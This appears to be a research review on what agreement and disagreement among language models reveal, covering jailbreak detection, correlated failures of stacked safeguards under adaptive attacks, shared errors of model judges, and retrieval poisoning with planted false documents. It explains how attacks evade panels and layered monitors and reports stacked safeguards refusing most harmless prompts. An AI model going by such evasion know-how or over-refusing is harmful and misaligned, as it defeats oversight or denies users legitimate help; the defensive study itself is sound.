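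Models can also agree on contested questions. Zheng and colleagues gave their ten models the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases and asked them to answer the main legal question in each. Every case had at least one dissenting justice, but the models' answers matched the Court's 91% of the time on average. Two models that each match the Court in 91% of cases can differ from each other in at most 18% of them.

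The models had probably learned the outcomes of many of these cases in training. If so, their agreement is good evidence of how the Court ruled, but not evidence that the law was clear. These cases divided the country's highest court, so an operator would be wrong to conclude from the models' unanimity that the question had only one reasonable answer.

### Using ambiguity to interpret a score

An uncertainty score is more useful when the operator also knows whether the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Two answers are valid, because the game has 256 levels but stops getting harder after 21. A predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance that the model's answer was wrong. A version that also accounted for ambiguity estimated a 0% chance.

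Their method first trains a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous. One version of the method then combines two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones:

error score = (1 − a) × clear-question score + a × ambiguous-question score

The version in the Pac-Man example instead adjusts a single error score in proportion to *a*. The table gives prediction–rejection ratios for the first version with Qwen3-14B. AmbigQA contains questions that people have checked for ambiguity, and TriviaQA contains ordinary trivia.

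| Dataset and uncertainty score | No ambiguity information | Classifier's estimate | Labels supplied with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| AmbigQA, six scores combined | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA, six scores combined | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Ambiguity information clearly helped semantic entropy, but it added little once the predictor had all six scores. On TriviaQA, the supplied labels helped much less than the classifier's estimates. A language model produced those labels, so they may be poor. The classifier may also have picked up other signs that an answer was wrong, in which case ambiguity explains only part of the improvement. The researchers chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used to report results, so the results are probably slightly better than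 they would be on new questions.

The tests also included questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The dataset accepts both yes and no as answers to these. When the predictor's input identified these questions, its ratio rose to about 0.97, but this mostly reflects the scoring rule. Uncertainty can't be evidence of error when neither answer counts as an error.

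### Whose disagreement do models reproduce?

Even if models disagree where people do, they may do so for different reasons. Most of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks are about what a text says. A person and a model can both have trouble with a vague sentence without sharing any values. On questions about values, the models' training could hide a human disagreement or create one that people don't have.

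*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives good evidence that a panel of models could be unanimous on a question that divides people. It compared the answers of 21 models with the preferences of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. People wanted answers to express widely different values, even within the United States, but all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values.

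Shared training data may be one reason for this, but the cause is uncertain. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models give similar answers to open-ended prompts, without establishing why. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper never measured how similar people's answers would be. It also repeats one of that paper's tests, using 50 answers from each of 15 models on 12 topics, and on every topic finds more than the two groups of answers originally claimed. The objection about missing human data doesn't apply to the five-country study, which surveyed people.

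The way a question is asked can also make models appear to disagree. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in several languages. In one comparison between languages, GPT-3.5's economic position shifted by 2.1 points, but the shift disappeared when the researchers reworded the questionnaire. Some other models' shifts remained after the rewording, so the questionnaire's wording doesn't explain every difference between languages.

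Even when models split over a real dispute, their split may misrepresent how people divide on it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* suggests that a prompt in Turkish may draw more on Turkish texts, which may favour Turkey's position on the Aegean islands, while a prompt in Greek may draw on texts that favour Greece's. The models' answers would then depend on which texts were in the training data and which language the operator used. If three of four models favoured one side, it wouldn't follow that three-quarters of informed people do.

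## What does agreement between models prove?

If a jailbreak gets all four models on a panel to comply, the disagreement score is zero, the same as for an ordinary request for a shortbread recipe. A detector that relies on disagreement will therefore miss an attack that changes every model's answer in the same way. Attacks on image classifiers can likewise make a whole ensemble assign high confidence to the same wrong label, and discussion can lead a divided panel to agree on a wrong answer.

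*Correlated error* is the tendency of different models to fail on the same inputs, often in the same way. Agreement between models is therefore reassuring only to the extent that their viewpoints differ.

### How often two safeguards fail together

Suppose an operator runs two safeguards on every prompt, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. More generally, if the safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

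p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share of attacks both safeguards would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the effect of correlation. In this example, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.6 adds 5.4 percentage points and both safeguards miss 6.4% of attacks.

| Outcome for an attack | Independent (ρ = 0) | Correlated (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards miss it | 1% | 6.4% |
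| Exactly one misses it | 18% | 7.2% |
| Both catch it | 81% | 86.4% |

A disagreement alarm goes off only when exactly one of the two safeguards misses the attack. If the safeguards fail independently, 19% of attacks get past at least one of them, and the alarm catches 18/19 of those, or about 95%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, 13.6% get past at least one, and the alarm catches 7.2/13.6 of those, or about 53%. The alarm now misses nearly half of these attacks, even though each safeguard is as good as before.

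### Seven safeguards around one model

Operators often stack safeguards, hoping each will catch what the others miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards: a guard model trained to recognise harmful text, two probes that read the protected model's internal activity, two filters for unusual text, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a version of SmoothLLM. They used 100 harmful requests and an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard. The main target was Vicuna-7B.

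They separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Do the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker adapts the prompt to each one?
- Do two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker beat all the safeguards working together?

The joint-failure formula applies only to failures on the same prompt. A request can get past two safeguards in different wordings, even though each safeguard would have caught the wording that got past the other.

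To get a baseline for the request results, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model three times with no safeguards. Successes in one run correlated with successes in another at 0.620 on average, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, while the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. They therefore couldn't distinguish any pair from the baseline.

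The safeguards still aren't independent. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646, so the two safeguards in each pair tended to fail on the same requests. But the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to a weakness they share. When the researchers controlled for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model, 71% of the average correlation in these pairs disappeared.

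Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1.000 on identical prompts because neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts. With either one, the attacker got the unprotected model's answer, so their agreement was no evidence that a prompt was safe. The guard model blocked 786 of the same prompts.

When the six safeguards other than the guard model worked together, 57% of attacks succeeded. The expected rate was 47%, the share of requests that beat all six in separate tests. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as expected. Adding the guard model cut the rate to 2%, but the guard model alone let through only 3%. Against a second kind of attack, it let through 19%. A failure rate, and any correlation calculated from it, may therefore apply only to the kind of attack tested.

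Stacking the safeguards also caused more refusals of harmless prompts than expected. The researchers tested 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Sixty were refused with at least one safeguard running alone. With all the safeguards running together, 83 were refused, including 23 that had got through every safeguard individually. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions, and combining them can produce refusals that none of them causes alone. The full stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

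The alarm thresholds didn't carry over between sets of harmless prompts either. Alotaibi and Ahmed set them to block about 1% of 805 general instructions, but at that setting one of the probes blocked 26% of the 100 harmless counterparts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

Both target models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, are small and date from 2023, and the study covers only single-message attacks. Llama-2 refuses more readily, so the attack worked only about 15% of the time even when the model was unprotected, and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable for comparison. Any measurement of correlated failure has this problem, because a safeguard that almost never fails gives researchers very few failures to correlate. The method therefore works worst on the most reliable safeguards, which are the ones an operator would most like to use.

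### Different models, same wrong answers

Models also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even independent models would agree more often than random choice predicts, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But some of the matches are hard to explain that way. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

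More accurate models had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models will agree often just because both are right, so their score is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

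where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3 = 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, the score is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

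Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The score rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions increased it only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

They also found that models grade similar models more leniently. One Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's free-text answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. So when an operator asks a second model to check the first, the two may agree because they share the same misconceptions.

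These models are old, but newer ones show the pattern strongly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges choosing the better of two responses. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-failure formula gives nearly the same ratio. With an 8% error rate and ρ = 0.56, two judges are both wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% for independent judges.

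The forecasting study *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, but the number is misleading. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as one.

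The error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error contains the same outcome, and that alone produces a high correlation. If two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1, on questions where half of the events happen, their forecasts are independent but their errors have a correlation of 0.75. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

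### How many votes is a panel worth?

If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, statisticians estimate the number of independent judges they are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation, ρ, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models and still found only about two effective votes.

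The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Their unanimous verdicts were therefore 90.9% accurate, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would be right about 99.99% of the time when unanimous. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all give the same wrong answer, so a check for disagreement would have flagged those items but missed the 29 unanimous errors.

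Some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided them. Models can also agree with one another more than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why school pupils had gone wrong in 100 maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78. Their agreement with the labels that human raters had settled on was only 0.52 to 0.60, and the raters' agreement with one another before they settled their differences was below 0.62.

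Unanimous answers are less reliable on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each medical question. On three standard benchmarks, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth, written to test experts, all eight answers agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong.

Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that a model's agreement with itself weakly predicted correct answers, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Self-agreement was least useful for the most consistent leading model tested. On difficult science questions, at least 80% of that model's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in nearly half of those cases.

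### What makes a viewpoint independent?

Choosing models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. That is an improvement, but the 21 judges were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was about the same between developers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and by 2 on Helm.

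Architecture, the basic design of the network, had a similar effect. On the larger leaderboard, models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 points more often. Goel and colleagues suggest that switching to Mamba, a design quite unlike the one behind most chatbots, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different. Shared training data might also explain why models fail alike, but Chang and colleagues' small models still failed on mostly the same jailbreaks after training on different data.

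Mixing strong and weak models increased independence much more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok on their own. Weak models make different mistakes partly because they make so many, so some of the apparent independence is noise.

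Agreement between personas of one model also calls for caution. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) used personas to judge which stories are alike. Their errors had a correlation of 0.46 in one set and 0.39 in another, where the perspectives were more distinct but the individual personas were less accurate. Voting across both personas and model families reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for the best individual. This result doesn't show that personas of one model, which share its weights, would resist an attack independently.

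Even a low average correlation doesn't prove that judges are independent. Hossain and colleagues simulated a case in which a group of judges with the same bias often outvoted the rest. They reversed the correct labels on some of the pairs where that group favoured one response. As they reversed more labels, the majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel appear more independent. An attacker who found a weakness in just over half of a panel could produce a similar pattern. The remaining judges would still dissent, so a disagreement alarm might catch this attack even though the majority vote wouldn't.

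### What a correlated viewpoint still adds

A second viewpoint can still be useful. In the example with two safeguards, adding the second one cuts successful attacks from 10% to 6.4%, even with a correlation of 0.6. Independent safeguards would cut them to 1%, but the benefit disappears only if the second safeguard catches nothing that the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that correlation "shrinks that gain without removing it".

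Their own results show that this defence of stacking is weakest against an attacker who can adapt. When they let the attacker adapt to each of four pairs of safeguards, no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. The formula's guarantee applies to a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who can keep trying isn't limited to that set.

The benefit of diversity is easier to see in forecasting, where nobody is trying to fool the panel. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from five models on 113 questions. Its scoring gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Most of the leading models made very similar forecasts. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but removing it from the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered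 it by less than 0.1 points, because the other models could replace them. The sample is small and the researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

A majority vote often fails to use the correct answers that extra models contribute. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed 31,900 groups of two to four models from a pool of 30. In every group, at least one member was right on some question that the group's most accurate model got wrong. Yet among groups of three, the majority vote beat the most accurate member only about 10% of the time. A lone dissenting model loses the vote but still sets off a disagreement alarm whether it is right or wrong, so the operator can't tell from the alarm whether the dissenting answer is correct.

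## Which further tests separate manipulation from ambiguity?

A dissenting answer may be false, or it may correctly answer a different reading of the question. Both kinds can appear together. Suppose a user asks "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" and a search program finds four documents. One gives 1963 for the basketball player. Another gives 1956 for a computer scientist with the same name. A third, which someone has altered, says the basketball player was born in 1998. The last describes the player's early career without giving a birth year.

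A good reply would give 1963 and 1956, explain that they belong to different people, and leave out 1998. A vote can't produce this reply, because only one document supports each year.

### Keeping valid answers while rejecting false ones

The example comes from RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 such cases that Wang, Prasad and colleagues built for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025). Each question has one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each answer. The researchers also included up to two documents of misinformation per question, which they made by replacing the correct answer in a real document with a plausible wrong one, and up to two documents that were irrelevant or of low quality.

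Their method, MADAM-RAG, has four steps.

1. Each document goes to a separate agent (a copy of the same model), which answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and lists the ones it considers correct, with an explanation.
3. The agents read the aggregator's list and explanation, and may revise their answers.
4. The process repeats until no agent changes its answer, for at most three rounds. The aggregator's last list is the final answer.

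In the example, the agents answer 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown". The aggregator should keep both 1963 and 1956, since they describe different people. But 1963 and 1998 describe the same person, so at least one of them is false.

This reasoning doesn't show which document is false. The career document does, because it says the player won a college championship in 1982. Yet the researchers' instructions to the aggregator include this example with a model answer that says the career document provides nothing useful and calls 1998 an error without explaining why. The example is better for teaching the aggregator to recognise two people with the same name than to find the false document.

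The next table compares MADAM-RAG with giving one model all the documents in a single prompt. A reply counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one.

| Model | Method | Misinformation only | Ambiguity only | RAMDocs (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Single prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Single prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
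| Qwen 2.5 72B | MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Single prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG gained 16 to 19 points when misinformation was the only problem, but 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, where it still failed on at least 65% of questions. The models tested date from 2024, so current ones probably do better, but the contrast suggests that handling misinformation and ambiguity together is harder than handling either alone.

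The aggregator contributed much of the benefit. On the misinformation questions, going from one round to three raised Llama's accuracy by 21.1 points without an aggregator and by 5.3 points with one. On RAMDocs, adding the aggregator in the first round raised the F1 score from 59.8 to 68.6 but made the system slightly more likely to omit valid answers. Wang and colleagues accept this because they consider a false answer more harmful than a missing one.

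A further test used 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents promoting a false answer. The two methods compared with MADAM-RAG each lost 46% in performance. MADAM-RAG also got worse but still outperformed them.

A deliberate attacker could be harder to stop than these word swaps. For example, the attacker could invent a third Michael Jordan, a violinist born in 1998. A system that keeps answers about different people with the same name might then keep the false one too.

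Later work gives mixed evidence for this approach. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted it to conflicts between Chinese and English documents, and at first it beat a single prompt. But a program that only followed fixed rules got a perfect score, which showed that the test documents contained obvious cues. Once the researchers removed those cues, the method did worse than a single prompt. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on RAMDocs. Models that judged all the evidence at once tended to discard too much of it, while finding the conflicts step by step kept more of the useful documents.

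### Testing one reading at a time

If the wording caused a split, clarifying the question should remove it. Hou and colleagues test this by adding clarifications to a question. One model writes the clarifications, the main model answers each clarified version ten times, and the system groups answers that mean the same thing. The ambiguity score is the mutual information between the clarifications and the grouped answers.

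For the US Open question, the clarifications would specify tennis or golf. If the model always answers Nadal for tennis and McDowell for golf, the split disappears within each reading and the score is 1 bit. If the model still alternates between Nadal and Novak Djokovic after the question specifies tennis, the remaining split has a cause other than ambiguity about the sport.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5 in 2023, using 200 questions from AmbigQA and a set of ambiguous instructions they made. The table shows AUROC for separating ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

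| Method | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers to the original input | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last row shows how much the test depends on finding the right readings. An operator won't have a list of them, and the ambiguity in AmbigQA is sometimes apparent only after reading several Wikipedia pages. If models still disagree after a model has clarified the question, the cause may be a reading that it missed.

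Even a perfect list of readings would not settle contested questions. The tea dilemma, for example, has only one reading, so its ambiguity score should be close to zero, but the models would still disagree. An operator who took that disagreement as evidence of manipulation would be wrong.

### Counting readings instead of answers

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that answers can make this test give the wrong result. First, different readings of a question can lead to the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the highest occupied floor or the highest tip, but the same building may be tallest by both measures. Second, a model can give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

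In their method, a model lists clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and, in one version, estimates how likely each reading is. The score is the entropy of these probabilities and doesn't take the answers into account. If the tennis reading has a probability of 90% and the golf reading 10%, the score is 0.47 bits, even if every model on the panel would answer Nadal.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models on ordinary questions, questions about images and requests for database queries. The version with probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It also used far less computation. On the database requests, it generated about 196 tokens per question, while Hou and colleagues' method generated 5,073.

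The accuracy gain is small, and an AUROC of 0.633 is too low for an automatic decision. A better reason to count readings is that the score depends less on the model's knowledge. When the researchers kept the clarifications fixed but used a smaller model to answer them, AUROC for the answer-based methods fell by up to 4.2 points on ordinary questions. The score based on counting readings also correlated less with estimates of missing knowledge in most settings they tested.

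### Making edits that don't choose a reading

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that a model has to understand a question to paraphrase it, and so may settle on one reading. If it paraphrases "the US Open" as "the US Open tennis tournament", the ambiguity is gone before anyone measures it. This objection is weaker against a method that deliberately lists several readings.

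The system edits the question using simple rules, which replace a word with a synonym, expand a contraction, add a short opening phrase such as "According to the passage", or change "who" to "which person". The model answers the original question several times and each edited version once, and the system measures how much all the answers differ.

On two sets of written questions and two sets of questions about images, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best earlier method for each model. In a related version that also reads the model's internal signals, replacing the simple edits with a model's paraphrases lowered AUROC on one image set from 0.708 to 0.637, which supports the objection. But on AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, the rule-based method was close to chance for two of the three models.

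The errors on one image set show why this kind of alarm needs a second check. With Gemma 3 27B, the method caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Nearly all the ambiguous questions it missed had an unclear reference, such as a "this" that could mean several objects. The model sometimes chose the most obvious object regardless of the edit. Almost half of the false alarms came from counting questions, where the answers varied because the model couldn't count reliably.

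JailGuard uses almost the same procedure but treats a large divergence as a sign of an attack instead of ambiguity, so divergence alone can't distinguish the two. Given this overlap, we would expect JailGuard's false alarms on open-ended requests.

### Examining how the answers differ

A detector can also check whether the answers contradict one another. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "What is the capital of Georgia?", which can produce Tbilisi or Atlanta, with "Where is the Colosseum?", which can produce Rome, Italy or Europe. Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be right under one reading of the question, while Rome, Italy and Europe are all true. A distance score may be high for both, but only the Georgia question is ambiguous.

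The ARCHIVE system collects ten candidate answers and uses a separate model to label each pair as agreeing, conflicting or neither. A small classifier then takes the pattern of conflicts as input. Suppose five answers are Tbilisi and five are Atlanta. Of the 45 pairs, 25 conflict, and each answer conflicts with five others. If nine answers to another question are Paris and one is Lyon, nine pairs conflict, and all of them include Lyon.

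Lee and colleagues associate widespread conflicts with ambiguity, and conflicts that all involve one answer with that answer being false. This distinction helps spot an isolated mistake or a single planted claim. But the Georgia pattern could come from either an attacker who planted the same false claim in half of the documents or a contested question that divides a panel evenly.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to diagnose why one model gives different answers to the same question. The first model answers each question ten times, and theiagnosis covers only questions on which its answers vary a lot. The second model reads all ten answers and attributes the variation to an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the first model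 sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. The second model could infer from these answers that the question needed a more precise date.

To check the diagnoses, the researchers clarified the questions and measured how much the entropy of the answers fell. On AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B's entropy fell by 37% for questions diagnosed as ambiguous, 24% for those diagnosed as missing knowledge, and 28% for those diagnosed as both. The reductions are in the expected order, but the differences are modest, and on one set of science questions GPT-3.5's reductions ranged only from 24% to 28%. The researchers had no reference diagnoses to compare theirs with, so they couldn't calculate an accuracy rate.

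One useful test for ignorance is to supply the missing knowledge and ask again. For physics questions that GPT-4o had answered inconsistently, a second model identified the missing fact. Adding a passage about that fact raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 30% to 72% and cut entropy by 47%. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose only from 28% to 35%. Many of the remaining errors in a manual sample came from faulty logic or arithmetic, so disagreement that persists after new information may still be a mistake rather than manipulation.

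None of the three diagnoses is manipulation. A model that has to choose from this list will give an innocent explanation for every attack.

Asking a model to rate a text's ambiguity can fail badly. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this on 20 policies built so that their apparent ambiguity was a poor guide to whether raters would apply them differently. The models' ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order, even when the prompt told the models to think about disagreement.

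Confidence is another possible clue. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) argues that real ambiguity should make models uncertain in similar ways, whereas confident contradictions suggest that the models are unreliable. This is reasonable to expect when a model detects the ambiguity. But models often miss a second reading, and they can also confidently give different answers to contested questions, so confident contradiction is weak evidence against an innocent cause. The paper concedes that some of its disputed cases have no single correct answer.

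### Patterns of disagreement in content moderation

Contested questions need a different test because clarification and more facts may not settle them. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) look at the reasons models give along with their decisions. Five copies of one model decide whether a social media comment should stay up. Each copy's prompt tells it to focus on one concern: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law.

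Each copy writes a justification, and a program measures how similar the justifications are. The copies count as agreeing if at least four reach the same decision. Combining agreement with similarity gives four patterns. The researchers compared these with human disagreement on 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset that keeps every annotator's rating.

| Reasons | Decisions | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
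|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most when the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. In one such case, a comment accused an unnamed group of "destroying everything we built". The copies identified the same degrading language and political context. Those focused on harm and community norms decided to remove the comment, while those focused on free expression and the law decided to keep it.

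The method had to find the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most. Its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the five votes and 0.73 for a classifier trained on human disagreement. The method also outperformed a simpler measure of how much the justifications differed. This advantage was similar with two other models but disappeared when all five copies had the same prompt.

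The table shows that people disagreed more about comments where the copies reached the same decision for similar reasons than about those where the decision was the same but the reasons differed. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that comments in the first group are candidates for automation. That group had only 41 comments, so its average is uncertain, but it doesn't support treating this kind of agreement as safe.

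The researchers warn against treating a split between their agents as a difference in human values. The split shows that the decision depends on the prompt. The agents' written reasons may be rationalisations, and people may disagree because a comment lacks context or because an annotator was careless. In the example, nobody could tell who the unnamed group was. The researchers are less careful in their theoretical discussion, where they call similar reasons with different decisions "the signature of irreducible value pluralism". Their experiments support only the weaker claim that this pattern helps predict human disagreement.

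The study also didn't compare manipulated comments with ordinary ones. A persuasive false claim could lead all the copies to discuss the same invented evidence but reach different decisions, which is the pattern the researchers associate with contested comments.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

Since these tests leave the cause uncertain, it matters what happens when the operator guesses wrong. The main responses have different costs.

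| Response | Cost if the input is innocent | Cost if the input is manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A legitimate user gets no help | The attacker learns that this attempt failed |
| Ask what the user meant | The user loses time, perhaps on a pointless question | The attacker gets another chance to reword the request |
| Give several answers | The reply is longer and may cover readings the user never intended | A false answer appears beside the true ones as a legitimate alternative |
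| Send to a person | The user waits, and staff spend time on a harmless case | The reviewer may believe the false evidence |

Asking the user what they meant works best for ambiguous questions, because the user knows which reading they intended. It does little for contested questions, and it fails when someone else has planted false information. A user who confirms that they meant the basketball player still can't tell the system whether 1963 or 1998 is correct.

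Models rarely ask for clarification unless a system makes them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but usually just answered it. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions without context. Refusals were even rarer. A system could also state its assumption, for example by answering "Rafael Nadal, if you mean the tennis tournament". This hardly inconveniences an honest user and lets them correct a wrong guess.

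Giving several answers suits both ambiguous and contested questions, but it is risky when some of the evidence is false. Wang and colleagues recommend caution, which reduces this risk by leaving out doubtful answers. But on a contested question, it could also leave out a minority view that informed people hold.

A person can examine evidence that the models overlooked, such as the championship in 1982. But Wawer and Chudziak didn't test whether their method helps professional moderators make better decisions, or how much work it saves them. The copies disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so sending all of those to a person would save little work.

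### A test with four groups

Researchers could test whether a detector responds to manipulation or to open questions by varying both in one experiment. The following design is a proposal with invented scores. "Open" questions include ambiguous and contested ones.

| Question | Score without manipulation | Score with manipulation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Open | 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.05 |

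This detector would look excellent in an experiment with only settled questions, because a threshold of 0.30 would flag the manipulated questions and no others. The same threshold would flag open questions whether or not anyone had manipulated them.

Comparing the same question with and without the attack isolates the effect of manipulation. This should be done separately for settled and open questions. Comparing manipulated settled questions with ordinary open ones would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the question type. In the table, manipulation would then appear to lower disagreement.

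The version without the attack should contain harmless text of similar length and style, since strange formatting alone may change the answers. Researchers should also look for drops in disagreement. On an open question, a successful attack might make models that previously disagreed give the same answer, which an alarm for high disagreement would miss.

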